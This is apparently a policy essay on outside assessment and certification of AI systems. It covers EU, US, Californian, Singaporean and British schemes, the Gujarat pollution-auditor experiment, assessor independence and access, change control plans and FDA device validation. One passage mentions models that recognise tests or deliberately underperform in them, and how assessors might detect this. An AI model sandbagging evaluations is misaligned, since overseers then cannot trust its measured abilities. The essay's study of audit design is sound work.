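Providers of general-purpose models cannot yet obtain a presumption of conformity in the EU, because the Commission has not asked for harmonised standards for these models. The Commission points providers to a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Signatories whose models may pose systemic risks, such as helping people make biological weapons, agree to test the models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They also agree not to store and analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, which helps keep test questions secret.

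A signatory can do without outside evaluators only if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found no one qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it lets the company that wants to release the model judge whether its own search was adequate and how much uncertainty to allow for.

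The code also calls for "risk assurance", which is easy to confuse with outside evaluation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists it among four responsibilities that a provider must allocate, alongside risk oversight, risk ownership, and support and monitoring. An internal audit team can do much of this work, so a provider that reports "independent risk assurance" may mean that one of its departments checked another.

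In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitment implements a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September. The minimum standards on internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the companies have to choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what those auditors will check. An auditor of internal controls would examine how a company manages risk, much as under ISO/IEC 42001, and might never test a model.

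Californian legislators have considered a more formal arrangement. Under the 2025 text of Senate Bill 813, the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI systems. Each organisation would have submitted a plan explaining how it would judge whether developers had reduced risks to an acceptable level, and the attorney general could have revoked its designation if the plan proved inadequate. Developers of certified systems would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

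Supporters of this model can argue that private bodies will update their criteria faster than a legislature, and that legal protection gives developers a reason to take part. But developers may prefer whichever body has the easiest criteria. Notified bodies in the EU also compete for clients, but they have to apply requirements they did not write. A state that lets certifiers write their own requirements would need enough technical staff to recognise a lenient plan. California's 2025 law on frontier AI only requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, not to hire any.

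In 2022 Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a testing framework with software that companies can run themselves. It has no overall pass mark and does not guarantee that a system is safe, so a completed report is closer to a structured disclosure than to a certificate. In 2025 a pilot paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants worked out what to test for each application, which produces practical experience that standards committees can use but makes results from different pairs hard to compare.

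Britain has concentrated on the people who assess AI systems. A government roadmap from September 2025 proposed a code of ethics and a description of the skills that AI assurance work requires, as steps towards a professional certification scheme. It treated accreditation of assurance firms as less practical in the short term, partly because firms must be assessed against agreed standards. BSI's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 was possible because that standard and rules for its auditors already existed. There is no equivalent for firms that test chatbots for harmful answers, so an accreditation body could check that such a firm's records are in order and its staff are independent, but would struggle to judge the quality of its tests.

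## Whether outside assessment makes results more truthful

Rules that require an outside assessor assume that developers' own reports are less reliable. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers have reasons to report favourable results.
2. Outside assessors do not share those reasons.
3. The assessors are competent.
4. They have enough access to find faults.
5. Their findings have consequences for the developer.
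6. Outside assessment therefore makes results more truthful.

An honest outside expert may miss a fault because the company withheld the relevant records, and an expert who saw everything may leave out a fault to keep the company as a client.

### Developers' own reports

Developers have a reason to report good results, because a high score helps sell a product and a low one can delay its release. Few go as far as Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests. A developer can also get a flattering figure honestly by choosing a convenient definition, as Epic did when it used billing codes to identify sepsis.

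Self-reported figures are not always inflated, though. Epic's figures for version 2 of its sepsis model were close to what outside researchers later found, possibly because Epic now expected outsiders to check. If so, outside assessment can improve developers' own reports even when the assessors find nothing wrong.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Outside assessors may also have reasons to report favorable results. Certification bodies usually depend on fees from the companies they certify, and a dissatisfied client can hire another body next time. Sometimes the assessor is hardly an outsider, as when the US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on Boeing aircraft.

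The best evidence on payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment on 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of the plants, chosen at random, under a new system:

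- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
- A central pool of money paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The researchers also took independent measurements at these plants to compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution.

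The old system was close to useless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Even if all seven plants that the auditors failed out of every 100 were over the limit, so were 52 of the 93 they passed, or 56%. Learning that a plant had passed therefore lowered the estimated chance that it was over the limit by at most three percentage points, from 59% to 56%.

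Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants also cut their pollution modestly, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from the regulator. 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, reported that the regulator was changing its rules in response.

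Every plant in the experiment had an outside auditor, so the study compares two ways of choosing and paying auditors. It does not test whether outside auditing is better than self-reporting. The changes were also introduced together, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from assigning auditors at random and how much came from auditors knowing that somebody might repeat their measurements.

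Pollution is also easier to check than most properties of AI systems. Accepted methods exist for measuring the dust from a chimney, so a large gap between two readings suggests one is mistaken or falsified. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes once got very different results for the same AI model, although neither had any reason to cheat. Back-checks can expose a dishonest AI assessor only where the test method is reproducible enough to rule out innocent explanations for such differences.

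Assessment of the most capable AI models currently looks more like Gujarat's old system than its new one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice up to December 2025. Evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts negotiated with each developer, and they depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Even an unpaid evaluator may therefore hesitate to publish a harsh report, in case the developer withholds access to its next model.

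Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. They also say fees must not depend on the result. But they accept that these measures are not enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 on payment models that do not make auditors depend on the companies they audit.

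Another common safeguard limits how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one client. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15%. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, counts roughly five frontier developers. A firm that audited all five for equal fees and had no other business would get 20% of its revenue from each, exceeding both limits. Taking on other clients could bring those shares down, but might leave the firm less time to develop the specialist skills that frontier models require.

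A central pool avoids this problem because the individual developer doesn't pay its assessor directly. Developers would pay into the pool, and the scheme owner would assign the assessors, much as the EU's AI Office will for some systems.

Government assessors are another option. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are so few developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with new models. They also worry about giving a single institution too much power over AI. These concerns are reasonable, but many contributors to their paper work for organisations that assess or insure AI, so they have some interest in a private market. A government that cannot hire enough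 experts to run the tests may also struggle to supervise private auditors.

### Whether assessors are competent

An independent assessor still needs a good method. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that covers both how an organisation built a system and how well the system works. The assessor first interviews people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders to the communities the system affects, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then grades each stage of the system's life on a four-point scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

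The assessor's checks include whether the developers considered how staff do the job without AI and whether the AI system fits the way the organisation works. The final report gives one of four overall ratings. One rating states that the assessor did not have adequate access, so the assessor can avoid guessing.

The researchers tried the method on two systems:

| | Document-tagging tool | Housing tool |
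|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Large private company | Large public agency |
| Purpose | Label business documents | Help allocate housing assistance |
| People interviewed | 4 | 7 |
| Status | Already withdrawn | Still in testing |

They also interviewed six experts, whom they found through their own contacts, industry organisations and referrals. Three had worked at large financial companies, two at a car company and one at a non-profit. The experts watched a ten-minute presentation and said whether they thought the method would work.

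Kim and colleagues report that the method was usable in both organisations and found problems specific to each system. They call this evidence exploratory, and it is quite thin. They used the first system to develop the grading scale, so only the second provides a fresh test of it. Nobody from an affected community, such as people who need housing, took part in either pilot. Two members of the research team carried out both assessments, so it is unclear whether other assessors would give the same grades. The researchers did not compare the method with a company's own assessment, so the study does not show that outsiders find more faults than insiders.

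Kim and colleagues say that a proper test of effectiveness would randomise organisations and follow them over several years. A quicker study could test only the assessors' competence, by planting known faults in a system, giving copies to several assessors and counting how many faults each one found. Accreditation bodies could then judge assessors on these results as well as on their qualifications and record-keeping.

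### What access allows an assessor to establish

Competence is of little use if the assessor cannot see the fault. A French manufacturer of breast implants, for example, hid its use of unapproved silicone from the notified body that audited it. In AI, access ranges from sending questions to a system to examining the whole company:

| Access | What an assessor can establish | What can remain hidden |
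|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | How often the system fails on the assessor's own questions, and some of the dangerous things it can do | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out, and differences between the tested system and the one customers use |
| Model internals and training records | Whether the developer's own tests support its claims, whether test questions were in the training data, and whether the model on sale is the one tested | Problems in models and records that the assessor did not sample |
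| The company's staff, decisions and full range of systems | Whether the company followed its own rules for release, and whether it has riskier systems elsewhere | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the records or monitoring tools |

Small additions to query access can tell an assessor much more about a system. Suppose the banking assistant has a separate filter that blocks answers containing account numbers. If an assessor sends 5,000 prompts and sees no leaks, either the model produced no account numbers or the filter blocked them. An assessor who can switch off the filter can find out which, and so learn whether the model might leak account numbers if an attacker got around the filter.

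Test records and access to a model's internals help assessors with questions they can't settle by prompting the model. If a developer runs an evaluation five times and reports only the best score, an assessor with the test logs can see the other four scores and can also rerun the evaluation. An assessor with access to the model's internal activity can look for signs that the model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms in them, though the detectors described above are not very accurate.

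Access to the company matters because a developer can be unsafe even if its product is safe. The public version of a model may have strict safeguards while employees use another version with fewer restrictions and more permissions. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that auditors of frontier developers should examine the whole company. Auditors would also need reliable records of the company's computing use to detect a large undisclosed training run.

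A January 2026 paper proposes four levels of assurance. The first combines a few weeks or months of testing with some non-public information, at an estimated cost of about $300,000 to $600,000. The second involves months of work with internal records and staff interviews, and might cost $1 million or more. The third and fourth would require continuous access and might cost several million dollars a year. All these estimates are very uncertain. When the paper appeared, only a few early examples of the first level existed, and the third and fourth were not yet feasible. Most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user.

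The access an assessor needs depends on the claim. To establish that CV software finds 90% of qualified applicants, a laboratory needs a representative sample and the version that customers use, but it doesn't need the model's internals. The claim that a company has no model that could help someone build a biological weapon is much broader, and would require access to all of the company's models. Requiring the deepest access for every certificate would waste money and expose secrets for little benefit.

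Companies may also refuse access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors treat an unjustified refusal as evidence against the company, as financial auditors can. At a minimum, the assessor should report the refusal. Otherwise, a company could get a more favorable report by withholding its worst records.

### What happens after a bad result

In Gujarat, the audit reports went to a regulator that could punish polluters. A report on an AI system has no similar consequences unless a law, contract or buyer imposes them. An EU notified body can keep a product off the market by refusing a certificate the law requires, but voluntary regimes have less power to enforce their findings.

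The signatories to the White House accord have a deadline for hiring auditors, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the end of January 2027. A committee could respond to a bad report by delaying a release, but the companies have not committed to any particular response.

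The accord also does not define what makes an assessor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not specify who is qualified to assess the companies or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could apparently help design a company's safety controls and then audit them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these requirements.

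Compulsory assessment can lack consequences too. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed US framework under which CAISI, a government centre for testing AI, would have to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI would have no power to block a model, and developers could release it if the evaluation missed a deadline. The evaluation would still inform the government and, if published, buyers, but a developer willing to accept bad publicity could release the model anyway.

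Developers often get a chance to fix problems before the auditor publishes. This makes systems safer and gives developers a reason to cooperate, but it also means that a clean report may describe a system that failed badly a month earlier. Auditors should therefore report the original faults as well as the repairs, at least to regulators, because a company that needed 20 serious repairs is more likely to have other faults it hasn't fixed.

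### The case against outside assessment

Google can afford a $500,000 audit, but the same audit would take a quarter of the revenue of a start-up with $2 million in sales. Most start-ups do not build frontier models and could use cheaper tests, so schemes should match the depth of assessment to the risk. A central pool could also charge companies by size. That would spread the total cost without reducing it, and buyers would probably pay much of it through higher prices.

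An audit that takes months can delay a useful product, or finish after the developer has replaced the model. Assessors can review things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, on a regular schedule and concentrate on the new system at release. A deadline limits the delay further, but it gives the developer a reason to hand over records late. The scheme could count the deadline from the day the assessor has everything it asked for, although the developer and assessor might then argue about what was necessary.

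Deep access could expose a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or details of its security. To reduce this risk, assessors can work on the company's premises, use computers that it monitors and accept liability for leaks. Protected computing environments could let them run tests without seeing the weights, and without letting the developer see the test questions. Brundage and colleagues cite a trial involving Anthropic and UK AISI, but it covered only small systems that were not in commercial use. None of these measures removes the risk that an assessor remembers one developer's methods while working for a rival. Assigning assessors to developers at random may increase that risk by moving them between competitors.

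Few people understand frontier models, and many of them work for the companies that build them or own shares in them. Strict rules on conflicts of interest shrink this pool further. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let others on the team do so if they disclose it. Recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead. This is a sensible compromise in the short term, but the lead auditor may not know enough to notice when a specialist is too lenient toward a former employer. Gujarat's system needed enough competent auditors to assign them at random, which will probably be realistic for CV software sooner than for frontier models.

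The most serious objection is false confidence, because a misleading certificate can be worse than none. A buyer who knows that only the developer has tested a product may check it carefully, but may skip those checks if it has a certificate. Stating the assessment's scope, level of access and exclusions helps careful readers more than others. Brundage and colleagues note that the public still expects financial audits to rule out fraud, although auditors promise much less.

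A scheme could also publish how often back-checks contradicted each assessor. In Gujarat, readers could have learned from such a record that a clean report meant almost nothing. Back-checking would work for a count of correct answers or leaked account numbers, but it is much harder to back-check an assessor's judgement that a company has a good safety culture.

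## What happens when a certified system changes

The evidence behind a certificate comes from one version of a system, so the certificate supports claims about that version only. The company may change the system the day after the tests, leaving the buyer with an outdated certificate even if the assessor made no mistakes. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October 2025 draft of the European quality management standard, requires providers to identify each version of a system, link it to its documentation and trace it to every business they supplied. But it only recommends linking the version to the models and datasets inside it, so a buyer who knows that a product is version 4.1 may be unable to find out which model it runs on.

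### What can change a system's behaviour

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank on regulation, sorts the changes that people make to AI systems into four layers:

- *The model.* A developer might retrain it on new data, compress it into a smaller model or make it forget something.
- *The rest of the system.* New tools, new data sources or a revised system prompt can give the same model new abilities.
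- *The safeguards.* A company might replace a filter or loosen a safety threshold.
- *The people and procedures around it.* For example, an employer might stop asking a second recruiter to check the CV software's rejections.

A system can also become less reliable even if nobody changes it, as EuroSCORE did. If a wave of scams hits a bank's customers, the bank's AI assistant may receive many questions about fraud, a topic the test hardly covered. A rule that requires reassessment only when the software changes would miss both cases.

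In the 2024 working draft of ISO/IEC 42007, the clause on vulnerabilities, patches and updates contains only a drafting note, which begins "Not sure how to tackle this". The editors supposed it was a matter of degree and suggested two options. The guidance could tell scheme owners to write their own rule, or a certificate could stay valid indefinitely unless the system got worse, for example by becoming less secure. The second option works only if somebody keeps testing the system to check whether it has got worse.

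*ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), a draft that went out for comment in August 2026, may settle how certification should handle changes to a system. The public ISO and DIN entries for the draft give its scope but not its clauses, so they do not show which approach the committee chose. Because the document is guidance, scheme owners will be free to choose a different one.

### Reassessing after every change

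The simplest rule is that any change ends the certificate until an assessor has tested the new version. This keeps the certificate accurate but gives companies a reason to leave security holes open, since fixing one would end the certificate. Bisconti and Galisai also warn that repeating a full evaluation after each update can be prohibitively expensive.

A cheaper version of the rule requires retesting only what the change affected. The Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product law, takes this approach even when a modification is large enough to create a new product. This works well for ordinary software with separate parts, where a new PDF reader is unlikely to affect the payroll calculation, but less well for a retrained model, because retraining can alter any of its answers.

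However, rerunning a test is often much cheaper than running it the first time. Most of the cost of testing the CV software came from having recruiters judge 800 applications, and a laboratory can reuse their judgements. But a developer who sees the results of every rerun gradually learns what is in the test, so the laboratory has to replace some of the applications each time.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

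The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties.

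CERRE tries out the definition on a retailer that buys software to screen applicants for entry-level jobs:

| Change | Substantial? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the software to decide on promotions, feeds it staff data and adds analysis of video recordings | Probably, unless the first assessment covered this |
| The retailer uses it for every job it advertises | Unclear, because the software is the same but affects more people |
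| The retailer retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | Unclear, because accuracy may shift between groups of applicants |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using the vendor's own settings page | Unclear, because the risks may change without any new code or data |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Depends on whether the first assessment allowed for it |

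Only the first row has a fairly clear answer. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on the question. CERRE suggests that the guidelines list changes that do and do not count, like the lists for medical device software. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or contributed to the series of papers. They would benefit from predictable rules, but so would assessors.

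Who decides whether a change is substantial depends on how the system was assessed. Under the outside assessment procedure in the European Commission's *Annex 7*, a provider must tell its notified body about intended changes, and the notified body decides whether they require a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Most high-risk systems, including CV software, go through internal control instead, so the provider judges its own changes. Classing a change as substantial creates more work for the provider, and an authority may never review a change that the provider classes as routine.

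The exception for planned changes is the most useful part of the definition but also the easiest to abuse, because a provider chooses how broadly to describe future changes in its first assessment. A plan to "retrain the model on new data as needed" would cover almost anything, so the exception restricts changes only as much as the plan does.

The draft of EN 18286 lists what a good plan includes: the expected changes in performance, a step-by-step procedure with test methods and numerical limits, and an assessment of how the changes affect each other. But it introduces this list with "can", not "shall", so a provider could leave out the numerical limits and still conform. If the published standard keeps this wording, notified bodies and authorities will themselves have to insist on the limits.

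### Surveillance audits and monitoring

Certifiers of management systems normally return once a year. A faulty update released at a random time will therefore wait an average of six months for the next audit, and even then the auditor may only review the company's records of changes without testing the product. This schedule suits products that rarely change better than a chatbot that gets a new system prompt every week.

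Monitoring can fill the gaps between audits. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to sort checks into three kinds, which for the banking assistant might be:

1. *Continuous measurement*, such as the share of conversations that end in a complaint.
2. *Periodic tests*, such as a monthly run of 1,000 questions about fees.
3. *Formal reassessment* when a change affects the purpose, the risks or the range of performance, such as giving the assistant the power to send money.

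They also want the provider to write down in advance which results will trigger a reassessment. Otherwise, a company could keep delaying one even after complaints double. The draft of EN 18286 similarly requires a provider, where applicable, to define what counts as a breach of its quality objectives, which could be a single event, several events within a set period or a gradual drift in performance. For the assistant, one payment to the wrong person might count as a breach, while wrong answers about fees might count only when there are twenty in a week.

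Monitoring is the only one of these methods that can detect a change in users, but it depends on somebody finding out the right answer. A customer who is charged the wrong fee may complain. But an employer usually has no further record of a qualified applicant whom its CV software rejects, so it would have to review a random sample of rejections to estimate how many were mistakes.

### A predetermined change control plan

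The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices seek advance approval for changes through a predetermined change control plan, which the agency reviews as part of an application to sell a device. According to *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA's final guidance for devices that use AI, the manufacturer can make the changes in an approved plan without a new application. The plan should describe the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely impact.

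Suppose a company sells a tool that reads chest X-rays and alerts doctors to a collapsed lung. The company wants to retrain it every quarter.

*The description of modifications* states which changes the plan covers. The company will retrain the model on recent X-rays of adults from hospitals that already use it. The purpose, model type and range of scanners will stay the same. Reading children's X-rays or detecting pneumonia would fall outside the plan.

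*The modification protocol* explains how the company will collect the images, retrain the model, test it and release it. For each test, the company draws 500 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 500 without, none from the training data. Three radiologists agree on the right answers. The new version has to meet three targets, one of them for portable scanners. Hospitals use these scanners at the bedside of patients who are too ill to move, so a missed collapse is especially dangerous there. If the new version misses any target, hospitals keep the old one.

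*The impact assessment* sets out the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol deals with the risks. Retraining should help the tool keep up with changes in patients and equipment. But if most of the new images come from one type of scanner, the model may get worse on the others, which is why portable scanners have their own mark.

The results of the first two retrainings might look like this:

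| | Pass mark | Approved version | First retraining | Second retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs found, out of 500 | 450 (90%) | 460 (92%) | 465 (93%) | 470 (94%) |
| X-rays correctly cleared, out of 500 | 425 (85%) | 430 (86%) | 435 (87%) | 440 (88%) |
| Collapsed lungs found on portable scanners, out of 100 | 85 (85%) | 90 (90%) | 89 (89%) | 79 (79%) |

The second retraining has the best overall figures, and a company with no plan would probably release it. But it fails under the plan because it misses 21 of the 100 collapsed lungs on portable X-rays. Hospitals keep using the first retraining while the company looks for the cause. The company cannot simply lower the third mark to 75%, because that would change the plan the FDA approved.

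The company can retrain the model and try again, but the protocol needs to limit this. A version that finds only 80% of collapsed lungs on portable X-rays in the long run still has about a 13% chance of finding at least 85 in a sample of 100. If the company tested five such versions on fresh samples, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50

or about even. A good protocol would therefore cap the number of attempts, or require a larger sample after each failure, and make the company report every attempt.

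Monitoring in hospitals takes longer to detect a decline than the test before release. If a hospital sees 50 collapsed lungs a month, its monthly estimate of the share the tool finds has a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points, so a fall from 92% to 88% could easily be chance. A year of data would reduce the standard error to about 1.1 points, but by then the company would have retrained the tool four times.

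*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application. The plan's main strength is that the regulator agrees to the pass marks before anyone knows the results. Its main weakness is that the manufacturer runs the later tests itself. A certification scheme could copy the plan but have an independent laboratory rerun some of the tests.

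### When somebody else updates the model

Many AI products run on a model that another company hosts. If that company replaces the model, a certified product can behave differently even though its provider has changed nothing and may not know about the replacement. The certificate still shows the correct version number for the product, but the test results are for a model that customers no longer use.

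The CEN-CENELEC draft requires providers to keep components from outside suppliers under the control of their quality management system, and to review unintended changes as well as planned ones. It lists matters to raise with suppliers, including known vulnerabilities and acceptance procedures, but the list omits notice of updates, so a provider may not learn of a change it is required to review.

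A provider can protect itself by requiring a fixed version of the model in its contract, with enough notice to test a replacement before the supplier withdraws that version. It can also send the model the same set of prompts every night and compare the results. If an update changes the outcome for 3% of inputs, the chance that 100 randomly chosen prompts all miss the change is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Because generative models vary from run to run, the provider first has to measure how much the results differ on nights when nothing has changed.

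Neither method is enough once the supplier retires the old model, which a small software firm has little power to prevent. A scheme should then suspend the certificate until the product has passed its tests with the new model. Buyers need to know whether the evidence applies to the product on sale, even if suspension may seem harsh on a provider that did nothing wrong.

An update can also cause problems in another company's product, even when it follows an approved plan exactly. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital in which one AI system estimates the risk of an operation. A second system uses the estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set how readily an alarm is raised on the ward. The maker of the first system retrains it on data from more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. But a given risk score now refers to a different mix of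 patients, so the alarm, which is still set for the old scores, may miss some patients who are deteriorating.

None of the three systems has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. The first maker may not know who uses its scores, and the alarm's maker may not hear about the update, so the hospital is probably best placed to test the systems together. It can do that only if its suppliers warn it before they release an update.

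### Many small changes

If the plan for the X-ray tool had no fixed pass marks and instead let each new version's detection rate for collapsed lungs be up to one percentage point lower than the previous version's, the rate could fall from 92% to 84% over eight retrainings that each followed the rule.

The individual steps would also be hard to detect. With 500 collapsed lungs in each of two separate samples, the standard error of the difference between two versions is

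√(2 × 0.92 × 0.08 / 500) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 points, so a real fall of one point would usually look like chance. The total fall of eight points is nearly four standard errors and would be obvious to anybody who compared the ninth version with the first.

The remedy is to compare every version with the one that the assessor tested, as well as with a fixed minimum. The AI Act's definition supports this approach, because it refers to what the provider planned in the *initial* assessment and to the system's purpose at that time. The draft of EN 18286 also suggests that providers assess the cumulative impact of all planned changes, but only as something they "can" do.

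Performance metrics cannot measure every kind of drift. CV software might gain a tool for scheduling interviews, then one that summarises them, then one that ranks the candidates. Its accuracy on CVs could stay at 93% even as the software took on a job that nobody had assessed. An expiry date helps because it forces someone to reassess the whole system, even if no single change was large enough to require it.

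### Continuous certification

Some of these problems would shrink if assessors never stopped testing. The argument for continuous certification goes roughly like this:

1. A buyer reads a certificate as a statement about the product on sale today.
2. AI products and their users can change at any time.
3. Evidence from a single assessment therefore goes out of date, often without anyone noticing.
4. Automated tests and logs can provide new evidence every day at low cost.
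5. The assessor should therefore keep checking, and an online register should show whether the certificate is still valid.

The 2024 working draft already lists continuous surveillance alongside periodic surveillance, and its editors note that some existing schemes check products continuously during production or use. The fourth premise is the weakest because, although counting leaked account numbers is easy to automate, deciding whether an applicant is qualified still takes recruiters.

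A more fundamental objection is that continuous certification makes the assessor part of the operation. If a company waits for the assessor's approval before every release, it may come to rely on the assessor for quality control and do less testing of its own. The assessor's staff would talk to the developers every week and start to suggest fixes. If the system later failed, they would have to judge a product they had helped shape.

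The rules for certifying AI management systems are already meant to prevent this. According to NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), a certification body may not recommend specific solutions for a client's AI systems or carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name. A certifier that ran a company's daily tests and advised on the failures would probably break both rules.

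The objection is strong against an assessor that approves releases or gives advice, but much weaker against one that only observes. The provider could run the daily tests and decide on releases itself. The assessor would receive the results automatically, repeat a random sample of the tests, and suspend the certificate if a rule fixed in advance required it. This is close to the back-checking in Gujarat.

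That rule would have to allow for frequent testing. If a weekly test wrongly fails a good system 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

so nearly every good product would lose its certificate at some point. Requiring a second, larger test before suspension would prevent most of these mistakes, at the price of a short delay when the fault is real. For a hosted assistant that changes every week, the extra testing is probably worth the cost. For an X-ray tool with four releases a year, an independent test before each release would protect patients sooner than a monitor that raises the alarm afterwards.

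## Lessons from medical device validation

Since 1976, the United States has required medical device makers to have evidence before they can sell most products. The EU has done so since the 1990s. Many newer devices contain AI, so medicine offers the longest record of how validation rules work in practice.

### Routes to the US market

The FDA demands more evidence for riskier devices and generally lets companies sell the lowest-risk ones without a review. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes three routes for the rest:

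| Route | Devices | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Low to moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one, which is called the predicate |
| De Novo | Low to moderate risk, with no suitable predicate | The device is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use, given the controls the FDA sets for its type |
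| Premarket approval | High risk, such as life support | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence |

A company seeking 510(k) clearance can use laboratory tests, clinical data or both to support its comparison with an existing device. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) found that 877 of 903 AI devices (97%) took the 510(k) route.

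A cleared device can become a predicate, so a chain of comparisons can stretch back decades to a product that nobody tested in patients. The X-ray tool had a similar problem, because its maker compared each version only with the one before. The FDA can break such chains by barring devices from serving as predicates. It has barred 1,758 since 1976, 84% of them since 2012. It also points out that most devices on this route use technology with a long safety record, and that fewer than 2% a year are subject to a recall in the two most serious classes.

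### A sepsis test with a narrow intended use

In April 2024 the FDA authorised the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, six years after Epic released its sepsis model. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, from the US company Prenosis, uses up to 22 facts about a patient, such as age, temperature and blood test results, to assign one of four risk categories. The De Novo order (FDA, 2024) limits its use to hospital patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. Hospitals wanted Epic's model to do something much broader, finding the patients whom doctors overlook, but the narrower use made clear exactly which patients Prenosis should test its tool on.

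*Analytical validation* checks whether a device turns its inputs into outputs correctly and consistently. For the ImmunoScore, testers added small errors to measurements such as blood pressure to see whether the score stayed nearly the same. They also left out some of the ten inputs that the software can estimate when they are missing. Passing both tests does not show that a tool can detect sepsis.

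*Clinical validation* checks whether the outputs match patients' actual condition when the device is used as intended. Innolitics, a consultancy that summarises FDA decisions, reports that the company used records and stored samples from 746 patients at three hospitals, none of which had supplied training data. Three doctors read each patient's full record without seeing the score and decided by majority whether the patient had sepsis.

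The company had set a minimum AUC of 0.75 in advance. The result was 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 0.86, so the device would have passed even if the rule had required the whole interval to exceed 0.75. Sepsis occurred in 3% of patients in the low category, 13% in the medium, 37% in the high and 70% in the very high. The 70% figure is imprecise, with an interval from 51% to 84%.

The public summary also reports that the company did not test the tool on anyone under 18 or validate it for intensive care or maternity units, and that a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis. Because the study used stored data, it could not show whether doctors treat patients sooner when they use the tool. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (2026) compared the tool with existing scores and blood markers in 6,027 adults, but it was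 also an observational study.

The order also requires manufacturers of every later device of the same type to test on representative patients, keep training and test data separate, report results for each site and relevant demographic group, and monitor performance after release. A competitor could use the ImmunoScore as its predicate but would still have to run a clinical test. A regulator can therefore accept similarity to an earlier device and still require evidence, if it has written down what evidence that type of device needs.

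This is close to the sector profiles that Bisconti and Galisai recommend for AI standards, although the FDA did not set a pass mark. The FDA requires manufacturers to justify their own pass marks on clinical grounds.

A stated intended use limits what a company can claim about a device, but has less effect on how customers use it. A hospital could still run the ImmunoScore on patients in intensive care, because the FDA generally does not regulate how doctors use a device once it is on the market.

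### How much evidence AI devices have

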